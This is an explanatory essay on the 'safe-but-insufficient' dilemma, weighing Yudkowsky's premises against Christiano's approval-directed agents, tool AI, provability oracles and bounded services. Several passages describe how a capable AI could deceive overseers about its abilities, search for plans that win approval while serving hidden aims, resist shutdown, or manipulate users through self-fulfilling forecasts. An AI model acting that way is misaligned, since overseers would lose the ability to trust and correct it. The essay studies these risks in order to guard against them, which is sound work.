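# The safe-but-insufficient dilemma for approval-bounded AI agents

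## What the dilemma says

An approval-bounded agent is an AI system that takes only actions its overseer, either a person or a person working with AI assistants, would judge good. The limit may be external, as when someone must approve each proposal before it goes ahead, or it may come from training, as when developers reward the agent for proposals that people rate highly. The appeal is much the same in both cases, because people would not knowingly approve a disaster, so an agent that does only what they would approve should not cause one.

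The safe-but-insufficient dilemma is an objection to relying on approval-bounded AI agents. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that such an agent is too weak for transformative work, and that an agent strong enough for it can no longer be controlled through approval. Transformative work here means work large enough to change humanity's situation with respect to dangerous AI.

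The best-known figures on MIRI's side are its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* examines one of the book's central arguments, that AI systems built with present methods will be too alien to be safe. The main reply to the dilemma comes from Paul Christiano, who thinks that many approved systems can strengthen the overseer step by step. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

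Christiano takes the danger seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) roughly estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the one-year risk of an AI takeover looked more like 10% than 1%. His disagreement with MIRI is about whether approval can be part of the solution.

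An aligned system tries to do what its overseers want and does not work against them, though it may still do the job badly. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, developers score an agent's behaviour and adjust the agent so that behaviour with a high score, or reward, becomes more frequent. Christiano warns that agents trained to get as much reward as they can might come to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that are merely correlated with reward.

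### The four premises

Yudkowsky makes his side of the case in scattered places, chiefly in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of difficulties on the website of MIRI, and in written exchanges with Christiano. Put in order, it comes to four premises:

1. An approved action can be no better than the overseer can recognise.
2. Transformative work needs actions beyond that limit.
3. Approval no longer holds an agent that is able to find such actions.
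4. No series of approved systems closes the gap safely.

If all four are true, no approval-bounded agent is both safe and sufficient, and neither is any chain of them.

Premise 1 is about recognising good actions, which is often easier than inventing them. Most people can confirm that a key opens a lock without being able to cut the key. An approved agent may well do things its overseer would never have thought of, but the overseer's judgement still limits it. Christiano describes this limit in *Approval directed agents*, an essay he wrote for Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment and other subjects. In the essay, an approval-directed agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano writes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is "limited by the minimum"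 of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because an action has to look good to both. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when Hugh is wrong.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit. He thinks an AI is much weaker than humans in a domain if people can fully understand all the effects of its actions there before it acts.

Yudkowsky argues for premise 2 from the fact that the problem remains unsolved. If people already knew how to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI, they could do it now without a machine's help. They cannot, so the AI has to contribute something they have not worked out, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. He argues that their own knowledge of the world will then not let them trace everything the sequence does, so they cannot check the plan before they use it.

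According to premise 3, an agent that can work out how to change the world against determined opposition can probably also work out how to get round one overseer. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that understands its own situation well enough can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, including about how capable it is, so a clean record of approved behaviour gives little assurance. A strong agent might still behave well under this premise, but something other than the overseer's approval would have to explain it.

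Premise 4 is meant to counter Christiano's reply. He proposes to let a person consult many copies of a weaker AI, a step called amplification, and to use the resulting stronger overseer to supervise the next AI. The premise would be true if the series of AIs stalled before reaching the level that transformative work requires, or if it reached that level but lost its safety on the way. Yudkowsky (2018) raises both objections in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. On safety, he points out that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole, and asks what further assumption would make it so. Christiano answered that he had never relied on the alignment of the parts alone. In his account, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures in a system, and he hopes to combine weak agents into stronger ones without introducing harmful pressures.

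Yudkowsky is making a judgement about practice. He says in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties is unsolvable in principle, and that people could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He doubts they will in the time available, when the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. "No series" in premise 4 therefore means no series that anyone is on course to build.

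### What follows if a premise fails

Each premise does a different job, so a different way out opens when it goes.

If approved actions can be better than the overseer can recognise, approval sets no fixed ceiling, and even a weak overseer might direct transformative work. Christiano suggests one way something like this could happen. Hugh might rate how a chess program explores possible lines of play instead of rating its final move. If the program makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh would approve of each, the program as a whole can be much smarter than Hugh. A defender of premise 1 can reply that the premise concerns only single steps, and that Hugh can still understand each one. That reply is fair, but it moves the dispute to premise 4, which concerns whether a great many approved steps add up to something safe.

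The simplest way out of the dilemma is for premise 2 to be false. A modestly capable agent whose every action people can check would then be enough for the work, and its developers would have no reason to build a stronger one.

Dropping premise 3 helps only partly. An agent could then find world-changing plans and still keep to what its overseer approves. But as long as premise 1 holds, the agent will carry out only the plans whose merit the overseer can see, and by premise 2 those are not good enough. The overseer gains a strong adviser that does not try to cheat, and could ask it to explain its plans or point out flaws in someone else's. The overseer could also trust it on things they cannot check, but they would then be relying on the agent's alignment rather than their own judgement of its actions.

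The argument needs premise 4 because the other three premises describe an overseer and an agent at a single moment. Those three could hold at every moment and the conclusion could still be false, if the overseer's limit rose over the years and work that was out of reach at the start came within it. Christiano therefore puts most of his effort into disputing premise 4, since he can accept that the overseer has a limit while denying that the limit is fixed.

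### The same argument in numbers

An invented scale makes the structure easier to see. Give every plan a level, meaning the skill it takes to tell whether the plan would work and do no harm. The overseer can judge plans up to level 100. The agent can devise plans up to level 140. The task needs a plan of level 150. A careful overseer approves nothing above level 100, because from there on a good plan and a ruinous one look alike. The highest level of approved plan is then the smaller of the two abilities:

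approved output = min(overseer's level, agent's level) = min(100, 140) = 100.

That is 50 levels short of the task, and 40 levels of the agent's ability go unused. If the developers improve the agent until it can devise plans of level 160, it can find a plan that would do the job, but the output is still min(100, 160) = 100. The improvement only raises the unused ability from 40 levels to 60.

| Overseer judges up to | Agent devises up to | Approved output | Task at level 150 |
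|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 100 | out of reach |
| 100 | 160 | 100 | out of reach |
| 150 | 140 | 140 | out of reach |
| 150 | 160 | 150 | within reach |

In the second row's case, the developers have two options. They can drop approval and let the agent act on its own plan of level 150 or more. The task may then get done, but nobody could tell beforehand whether that plan was one of the good ones. Or they can improve the overseer, though the third row shows that this is not enough by itself, since the agent must also be able to find the plan.

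Christiano's reply amounts to raising the overseer's level in stages. For example, approved systems at level 100 might help the overseer judge plans at level 110, systems approved at 110 might help them reach 120, and so on, up to 150 after five steps. Yudkowsky's objections correspond to two ways this could fail. First, the gains might shrink. If each step adds half as much as the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), the overseer never gets past 120. Second, the gains might hold up, but an assistant along the way might give bad advice that the overseer can't yet detect, and the later levels then would not work as a safeguard.

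The example's single scale leaves out a lot about real overseers. They judge some kinds of plan better than others, and their judgement gets worse gradually instead of failing abruptly at 100. They also make mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends on the kind of agent they are overseeing, and "bounded" can mean two different things here.

### Two readings of "bounded"

On one reading, the agent is weak. Suppose it cannot devise any plan above level 90. An overseer who can judge plans up to level 100 will understand everything it proposes, and any plan they approve by mistake will still be at most level 90. People are safe mainly because of the agent's lack of ability, rather than the approval process. Yudkowsky calls such systems passively safe. He objects that they are useless for the purpose, and has called the trade-off "safe-but-useless". Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* poses the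 open problem of proposing an AI whose limits make it much safer but which can still do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe.

On the other reading, the agent is strong and approval filters its choices. It can devise plans of level 160 but carries out only those that pass at 100. In daily use it may look no different from a weaker agent, but it still has the other 60 levels of ability, and people are safe only as long as the filter works. Yudkowsky compares an AI doing work on this scale to a nuclear core, which engineers keep from melting down by actively maintaining the properties that make it safe.

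Christiano sees the strong, filtered agent differently. In *Approval directed agents*, he writes that if Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem is that Arthur cannot use all of his intelligence to devise excellent plans. Christiano considers this a serious problem, but one that people can fix by trial and error, without nasty surprises.

Much of the difference depends on whether approval is an external check on the agent's plans or the agent's own rule for choosing them. If an agent has aims of its own and an overseer checks its plans, it has every reason to search for plans that serve those aims and also win approval. It searches with an ability of 160, while the overseer judges with an ability of 100. In Christiano's proposal, the agent chooses actions by forecasting Hugh's approval and has no further aim for a clever plan to serve. He still sees a risk that Hugh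 might give high ratings to actions he does not understand, and that an agent maximising those ratings might find and take such actions. His remedy is to have approval govern the agent's internal steps too, so that it never searches for errors in the ratings. Yudkowsky objects that current training gives developers no general way to put such a rule inside a system or verify that it is there. They can reward approved behaviour, but an agent with other aims could behave the same way while waiting for a chance to pursue them.

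MIRI's argument needs different premises for weak and strong agents. Premises 1 and 2 are enough against the weak agent, which will do no harm but will not do the job. The strong agent might be able to do the job, so the argument against it depends mainly on premise 3. Yudkowsky says that people keep asking him why AI could not simply stick to some task X that seems safe. He says he nearly always answers either that X in fact takes powerful thinking that is not passively safe, or that doing only X will not prevent another developer from destroying the world six months later.

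## Tools, oracles and other limited AI designs

The dilemma is older than the debate about approval, and it applies to other ways of limiting an AI. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-led, would not recommend donating to the institute, which was later renamed MIRI. One of his complaints was that its researchers assumed an advanced AI would be an agent and neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

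### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. He described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user a summary of the action, its likely effects and other high-scoring options. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in most or all modern software, and so could leave the execution out. He also saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about any state of the world.

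A tool of this kind is effectively approval-bounded, since nothing happens until a person has looked at a plan and acted on it. Karnofsky also expected it to be powerful enough. He thought a generally intelligent tool could help people so much in designing a safe agent that MIRI's earlier theoretical work on the problem would become irrelevant.

In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky accepted that tool AI might be the best design, but he thought plain English phrases such as "show the user a plan" hid most of the difficulty. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that works out what the user wants, predicts the result of every possible action and reports the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had explained how to build four parts of this tool: the understanding of the user's aims, the model of the world, the planner and the explainer.

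The planner is a problem because no computer can check every possible action, and even Google Maps does not check every route. On hard problems, a planner has to invent good options. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much ability that can take. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on their work would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

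The explainer matters most for approval. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky argued that if a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot even verify that the protein will fold as intended. The protein example is dated, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts protein structures and laboratories can test the predictions. But showing that the protein cures cancer and does no harm would still take trials on patients.

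Developers might respond by building the tool to prefer plans that users understand. They would then have to score it on some measure of the user, and Yudkowsky expected any such measure to cause trouble. If they score the accuracy of the user's beliefs about what will happen, the tool may do well by making a harmful prediction that comes true because the user believes it. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and the cure free. If they score how good the outcome is, the tool may do better by telling the user something false that leads to that outcome. Yudkowsky claimed only that the design was less simple than it sounded, not that any particular failure was certain.

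Karnofsky answered in the comments that ordinary software also represents the world in ways people would not recognise, and that engineers have repeatedly dealt with this by building good interfaces. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its outputs would be much harder to explain than those of Google Maps. Karnofsky suspected that its builders did have good ways of understanding it. Neither settled the point, but the large neural networks that now dominate AI support Yudkowsky's side, since their developers did not write the steps they use to reach an answer.

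Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people would stick to tools. Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore MIRI's safety theory too, and that the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to MIRI, but it means tool AI does not solve the problem by itself, because somebody still has to provide the security. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without asking, from cars that adjust their fuel mix to programs that trade shares in microseconds, because consulting a human is impractical or adds too little. He has been largely right about the incentives, as AI companies now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.

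In the same reply, Yudkowsky said he had thought a lot about what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but that he had made little progress on stating it precisely.

### Question-answering oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In 2012 people used the word for two designs. One was an agent with its own aims, confined so that it could affect the world only through its answers. The other was an AI whose only aim was to answer well. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish tools from both, since a tool in his sense has no aims. Yudkowsky regarded the tool as another kind of oracle, one that answered with plans.

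Limiting an AI to answering questions does not remove its influence, because people act on the answers. The nature of that influence depends largely on how developers score the answers. *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes two approaches. If developers optimise an adviser for the results its clients get, it can raise its score by steering their decisions, so optimisation favours manipulation. Developers can instead optimise it for results given each action the client might take. The adviser then gains nothing by persuading anyone, and can set out the options with their projected costs, benefits and risks.

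Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. His distinction also only partly protects against the case of the despairing patient, where hearing the forecast helps make it true. A more drastic remedy is to limit what the oracle can say.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky took this remedy almost as far as it will go on Arbital's page *Relevant limited AI*. His example is an oracle that does nothing except prove theorems, and it works like this:

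1. People give the AI a mathematical statement in a formal language.
2. The AI, inside a shielded box, writes a proof and submits it to a checker.
3. The checker is a simple program in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and the AI does not know its exact code.
4. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not.
5. The checker discards the proof, so people see only the single digit.

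This design might be containable, which for Yudkowsky means that the AI has no kinds of options that people do not know about. Nobody reads anything the AI writes, so it cannot persuade or mislead people in words. The AI does not know the checker's code, which makes it harder to craft a "proof" that exploits a bug. If the checker is sound, it will never return a 1 for a statement that cannot be proved. The AI could hold back a proof it has found, so a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. But even a thousand questions would let out at most a thousand bits, about as much information as one sentence of ordinary text.

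The oracle also avoids the limit that approval normally sets, because a checker, rather than a person, verifies its proofs. The checker can verify a proof far beyond what its owners could follow, so they can trust an output of 1 without understanding why the theorem is true.

Yudkowsky objects that he knows of no important use for a provability oracle, which tells people which theorems are provable in standard set theory. He writes that nobody has stated a plan that could save the world if only people had this superhuman ability. Urging everyone to build only provability oracles would not help either, because humanity cannot coordinate well enough to stay with one kind of AI indefinitely, and the oracle has no obvious use that would prevent anyone from building the other kinds.

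People could combine such an oracle's verdicts to build something larger, such as a fast algorithm for some problem. They would ask for a proof that one exists whose code begins with 0, ask about 1 if no proof arrives, and then do the same for each later digit. An algorithm 1,000 digits long would take at most 2,000 questions, and the checker would guarantee that it met the formal specification. But where either digit would work, the AI could decide which one people got by withholding a proof. It would in effect be choosing among all the algorithms that satisfied the specification, including any with a harmful property that the specification failed to rule out. Using the oracle this way therefore makes it more useful but weakens its containment.

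The page's open problem is to find an important task that a limited AI could carry out. Yudkowsky suggests three kinds of limitation that might make this easier:

- The task could have an end state that is exceptionally easy to specify, which would help if researchers also had a trustworthy way to keep the AI's side effects small.
- An agent that uses known algorithms and does not improve itself might be able to do it, so that developers would not have to keep a self-modifying system stable.
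- The AI could have very few options, few enough to contain it, with a trustworthy solution among them that people could not otherwise find.

The page was also meant to list what goes wrong with proposals that "we just need AI that does X", but Yudkowsky left only a note to fill in that section later. The provability oracle is therefore an illustration of the dilemma, and the page contains no proof that every limited design must fail in the same way.

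### How useful is useful enough?

Christiano commented under the page that Yudkowsky normally set the bar too high for himself, but would be justified in setting it much higher in this case. Christiano gave the example of a safe AI that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work. Such a system might be useful, he wrote, but it would not resolve the dilemma unless very good coordination also kept people from deploying the cheaper, unsafe one.

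Relying on a safe but less capable AI could take a lot of coordination. Suppose ten companies have equal budgets, and each budget pays for ten units of work by an unsafe AI or one unit by a safe one. If nine companies choose the safe AI and the tenth chooses the unsafe one, the nine get nine units of work in total and the tenth gets ten.

Christiano's proposed standard was a safe system that acquires resources, produces goods, influences politics and otherwise acts in the world nearly as effectively as any unsafe system people could build with the same technology. He thought meeting this standard mattered much more than whether the system would stay safe if it suddenly became infinitely powerful.

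He takes the same view in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, where he describes his goal as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. By this measure, a technique that made AI systems 1% harder to deploy would be fine, but one that fell further behind as AI improved would not. His example of the second kind is a car that learns to drive by copying people. A human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the brake lights ahead, and the car would copy that delay however good its learning became, while a system free to find its own way of driving could react sooner.

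Christiano suggested that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about usefulness because they expected AI to develop at different speeds. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, one project might get far enough ahead to use an inefficient safe system once, for something decisive, before any rival caught up. In a slow takeoff, many developers would compete for years, and a tenfold loss of efficiency would put the safe system at a disadvantage throughout. Christiano argued that assuming a fast takeoff, which most discussions of AI safety treat as cautious, may be less cautious here because it makes a large loss of efficiency look tolerable. Yudkowsky, who was revising the page at the time, accepted that his definition depended on the speed of takeoff and said he would need to flag this.

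### A machine-checked proof in 2026

The provability oracle was a thought experiment, but in 2026 Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem, a famous statement about whole numbers, by conventional means in the 1990s. Hardly anyone could read Claude's proof, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

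Mo Putera describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude could make progress on it. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with long experience of Lean, concluded that the resulting proof establishes the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

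These results support the part of Yudkowsky's example that concerns trust. A person reading one line a second, without a break, would need more than six months to read the longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People accept it because they can check the short formal statement of the theorem and trust a program to check the steps. So an overseer can sometimes recognise good work that is well beyond their own understanding, but they need an exact statement of what counts as success. Nobody has such a statement for "this plan will make AI safe for the world".

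The proof is a weaker test of containment, because Claude handed over the whole text. Even at ten characters a line, 13 million lines come to about a billion bits, compared with the oracle's single bit. Mathematicians benefit greatly from having the text, since they can learn from it and reuse its methods, but its length also gives an AI plenty of room to include material that its users did not ask for. Lean guarantees only that the theorem follows from the axioms, not that the text conveys nothing else to a reader.

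Proofs can also have practical uses. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that people believe are hard, and a theorem about one of them could change how governments and companies protect their data. This makes the oracle seem less useless, at least if people ask it good questions.

Even so, a result in number theory or cryptography, such as knowing whether a cipher is strong, does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's request for a plan is still unanswered.

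### Bounded services and bounded domains

Perhaps no single task has to be sufficient. Drexler's report describes a world that gets the benefits of superhuman AI from a very large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. One service develops new services, so AI can speed up AI research and the collection can come to cover almost anything people want done, without any one system pursuing open-ended goals. In his simplest example, a translation service might surpass every human translator and draw on broad knowledge of the world, and still do nothing except translate.

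Drexler applies the same idea to engineering design and planning, which he thinks developers can divide into subtasks that do not require an agent. People would guide and review the work, and he sees their involvement as a source of value rather than a delay. Systems that predict human approval could help them review it, an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

This directly challenges the premise that transformative work lies beyond what an overseer can judge. If Drexler is right, an overseer could judge each piece of the work even when they could not judge the whole. He also argues that general agents would offer no compelling value over the services, in which case the safe design would be at no disadvantage and would meet Christiano's standard. The demand for AI agents since then counts somewhat against his view, though he could class many of those agents as services because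 his model includes agents that do bounded jobs for customers.

Drexler warns that the services in his model could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop. He also says more research is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. The services might help people defend themselves against dangerous agents, but someone would still have to organise that defence. Services that are harmless individually might also be harmful in combination.

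A more recent proposal keeps the agents but restricts their abilities. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities. An AI in this zone is strong enough in some areas to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence, but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. His proof of concept is AlphaFold, which has removed bottlenecks in biology and will not end the world by itself.

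One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A human or a conventional program checks every experiment for safety before it goes ahead, and promising drugs still go through full trials. Because nobody can be sure exactly where an AI's abilities end, he also wants people to be able to notice harmful effects early and interrupt them.

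Mateusz thinks the design eases three problems with tool AI. Agents are more useful than tools in many areas, so people have a reason to break rules that restrict AI to tools. The definition of a tool is vague enough for people to meet it while ignoring its purpose. A sufficiently intelligent tool might also make itself more like an agent, because agency helps in achieving most goals. A bounded AI can act for itself within its domain, so there is less to gain by evading the limit.

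The drawback is that developers must understand the domain well enough to know which limits are safe. Mateusz therefore excludes automated AI safety research as a whole, because people understand it poorly and mistakes could do great harm, though he would allow subtasks that people can reliably check. Karnofsky had hoped to use tool AI for this kind of research. If Mateusz is right to exclude it, bounded AI may be excellent for medicine without helping to solve the problem of dangerous AI.

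A critic in the comments made a similar objection, arguing that even if bounded systems proved valuable, somebody would still build stronger ones. Convincing the leading companies to stop would not be enough, the critic said, because many others would soon be able to build them too, and a world sensible enough to stop at bounded systems would not be rushing ahead now. The critic thought bounded AI should aim at a pivotal act, meaning one large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Mateusz replied that people's sense of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already widely used, so a good alternative might change what they want to build, though he did not claim this would be easy.

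The critic also doubted that developers yet know how to make an AI reason very well in a narrow domain without also making it able to reason about things like taking over the world. Mateusz argued that an AI can be strong at one task and weak at another, citing OpenAI's o1, which could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. He acknowledged that such gaps might not last. AlphaFold still supports his view, because it is a specialised system that became very good at one thing. The Fermat proof is evidence against his view, because Anthropic used a general-purpose model even though proving theorems is about as narrow and checkable as a task can be.

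## Christiano's approval-directed agents, 2014 to 2016

In December 2014, Christiano proposed changing how an AI chooses what to do, rather than restricting what it may do or say, as tools, oracles and bounded services do. Most AI safety work at the time was based on the assumption that advanced AI would pursue goals, and aimed to make those goals agreeable to people. Christiano thought goal-directed AI might not be inevitable, and called his alternative approval-directed behaviour.

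### The decision procedure

In Christiano's essay on Arbital, an agent named Arthur predicts how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not need to rate anything, because Arthur acts on the prediction alone.

About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote the rule as a formula. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), where V(*a*) is how good the operator would, on reflection, consider *a*. A goal-directed agent instead maximises a utility function U, which scores outcomes.

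The two rules can lead to different choices when the overseer cannot foresee an action's consequences. Suppose the best move in a chess game is to give up the queen, because this forces a win 15 moves later. A goal-directed program that sees the win gives up the queen. Arthur does so only if he expects that Hugh, after long thought, would rate the move highly. If he expects Hugh to still consider it a blunder, he keeps the queen and may lose.

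Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say, so how Hugh assigns ratings also matters. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests two remedies and would probably use both. Hugh can reward driving only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or he can make the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, if staying put always earned 0.995, Arthur would stay put, because the expected rating for driving would still be only 0.99.

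### The limit Christiano accepts

Christiano accepts that the quality of these decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable. If Arthur could predict all of Hugh's ratings, Arthur would in effect be carrying out Hugh's instructions, and only Hugh's ability would limit the decisions. The first half of the dilemma, that approval makes an agent too weak, starts from the same premise.

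Christiano argues that Hugh would still have reasons to want Arthur, partly for ordinary automation. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many agents while doing something else. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real one could, and can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The limit is set by this better-equipped judge's ability, which may be well above the real Hugh's. But Arthur has to predict what the judge would conclude, and giving the judge more resources can make that harder.

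Christiano also argues that judging actions demands much less of an overseer than judging outcomes. A person might have to become far wiser than anyone is now to score a whole future, which might cover billions of years and societies unlike any that exist. The person needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more, to judge its action. He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, and doesn't need to know which box actually does.

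This makes approval much easier to define, but knowing "everything the AI knows" is hard if the AI is very capable. Christiano recognised this and considered it a key open question whether people could use AI assistants to understand everything their AI systems understand.

### What the limit buys

Christiano expected approval-direction to compensate for this limit by making design mistakes less damaging. If Hugh were apathetic and would look at proposals only superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. By contrast, a goal-directed agent with slightly wrong goals has a reason to conceal the error and work against its users. Christiano expected the same contrast in many cases where Arthur misunderstands Hugh, and thought Arthur would probably end up inert rather than hostile.

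Approval-direction also allows for some behaviour that is awkward to build into a goal-directed agent, such as accepting shutdown. A goal-directed agent has a reason to resist being switched off. An approval-directed agent shuts down if its overseer would rate shutting down highest, even if it believes it could serve its users better by carrying on. Christiano also discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers disassembling its user's brain to learn what the user wants. He writes that an AI doesn't need to be a genius to work out that the user won't approve.

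A second benefit is that developers commit themselves to less. An AI may never correct wrong goals, a bad theory of rational choice, bad starting beliefs or a bad attitude to infinite quantities. MIRI was studying such questions because it thought developers might need the answers before they built a powerful agent. Christiano thought approval-direction could leave many of them open, since Arthur can respond to an unforeseen situation by doing what Hugh would approve of at the time. If Hugh approves, Arthur can also revise his own reasoning, or even change who oversees him. A commenter on a later repost of the essay warned that someone might manipulate Hugh into handing over the role. Under Christiano's rule, Hugh would have to recognize the manipulation himself.

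The third benefit, which bears most directly on the dilemma, is that developers can start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, or could himself oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano expected this to work if the early overseers approve of moving to stronger ones and can recognise an appropriate improvement. Improving the overseer makes the limit temporary, but a smaller form of the original difficulty remains, because at every stage somebody has to recognise a judge better than themselves. Christiano later developed the idea into amplification.

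Graceful failure is the most questionable of these benefits. An apathetic overseer is an easy case because anyone can see that the resulting work is poor. A worse case is an action that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly, because Arthur may carry it out very skillfully. Christiano's attempt to deal with this case is the most unusual part of the proposal.

### Approval inside the agent

Arthur needs to forecast Hugh's ratings well, and he might do this by pursuing goals internally. For example, he might run a calculation because it will help him forecast accurately. He would then have internal goals even though he looks approval-directed from outside.

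Christiano's solution is to choose the internal steps by approval as well. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares two ways of organising this:

- Arthur can judge every internal step by the approval it wins for the action he finally takes.
- Each internal step *i* can have its own approval function, Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that step.

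Suppose one possible step is to search for wording that Hugh would misread. The search is worthwhile under the single standard because it raises the rating of the final action, but under separate standards Hugh would judge the search itself and reject it. Christiano preferred separate standards wherever developers could implement them. He warned that if they used only crude rules to approximate each Vᵢ, the agent might in practice follow the single standard, though he didn't think this would be a serious problem.

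An approval-directed program cannot base its lowest-level operations on approval. It moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction, and checking whether Hugh would approve would itself involve moving data. Christiano replies that goal-directed programs also rest on instructions and simple rules that a programmer chose. For higher levels, he gives an example from his own work. He had written a function to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model on them. The model would then choose a method, or request more examples from him when it was unsure.

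This also changes the limit on ability, because an agent made of parts that Hugh oversees can, as a whole, make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. Christiano calls this "a feature, not a bug". It gets past the limit, but it makes approval less reassuring, because Hugh has approved the steps without being able to judge their overall result.

Critics doubted that approval-direction really differed from pursuing a goal. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice distinguishes two forms of this doubt. The first is that the agent still maximises approval, so it may try to trick the overseer. The second is that the best way to predict the overseer may involve creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, which eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them. According to IssaRice, part of Christiano's answer to the first is that the agent searches over single actions,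 so a plan to brainwash the overseer would need a chain of actions that each win high approval on their own. The protection this gives depends on what counts as a single action. "Move this file" leaves little room for a scheme, but Christiano sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action.

Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. In 2014 he doubted that developers could do so by searching blindly through possible agents and keeping those that scored well. They would have little control over how the selected agent worked internally, and an agent that maximised approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it. He later came to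 think that such a search, including the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, probably could produce approval-directed agents. Finding out how, or exactly what stood in the way, became his main priority. In 2025, researchers tested MONA, a related training method.

### Act-based agents

In *Act based agents*, Christiano grouped approval-direction with two similar designs. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer. All three are act-based agents, which serve the user's short-term preferences. A chess player's preferences may range from castling to keeping a bishop, winning the game and living a fulfilling life, and an act-based agent serves those near the castling end. Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what separates such agents from ordinary goal-directed ones.

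Christiano was clearer about their shared weakness, which is that "they only have as much foresight as the user". He thought this was also partly why they were robust, because if people can't understand how an action helps them, the agents don't take it. For the agents to act wisely, their users must be wise and roughly the agents' intellectual peers.

Christiano thought this might be a realistic aim, because users can get help from other AI systems and can delegate to people they trust. Users also don't need to be quite as smart as the AI, only "within striking distance". He suggested it would be fine if a person took a few days to understand and evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds.

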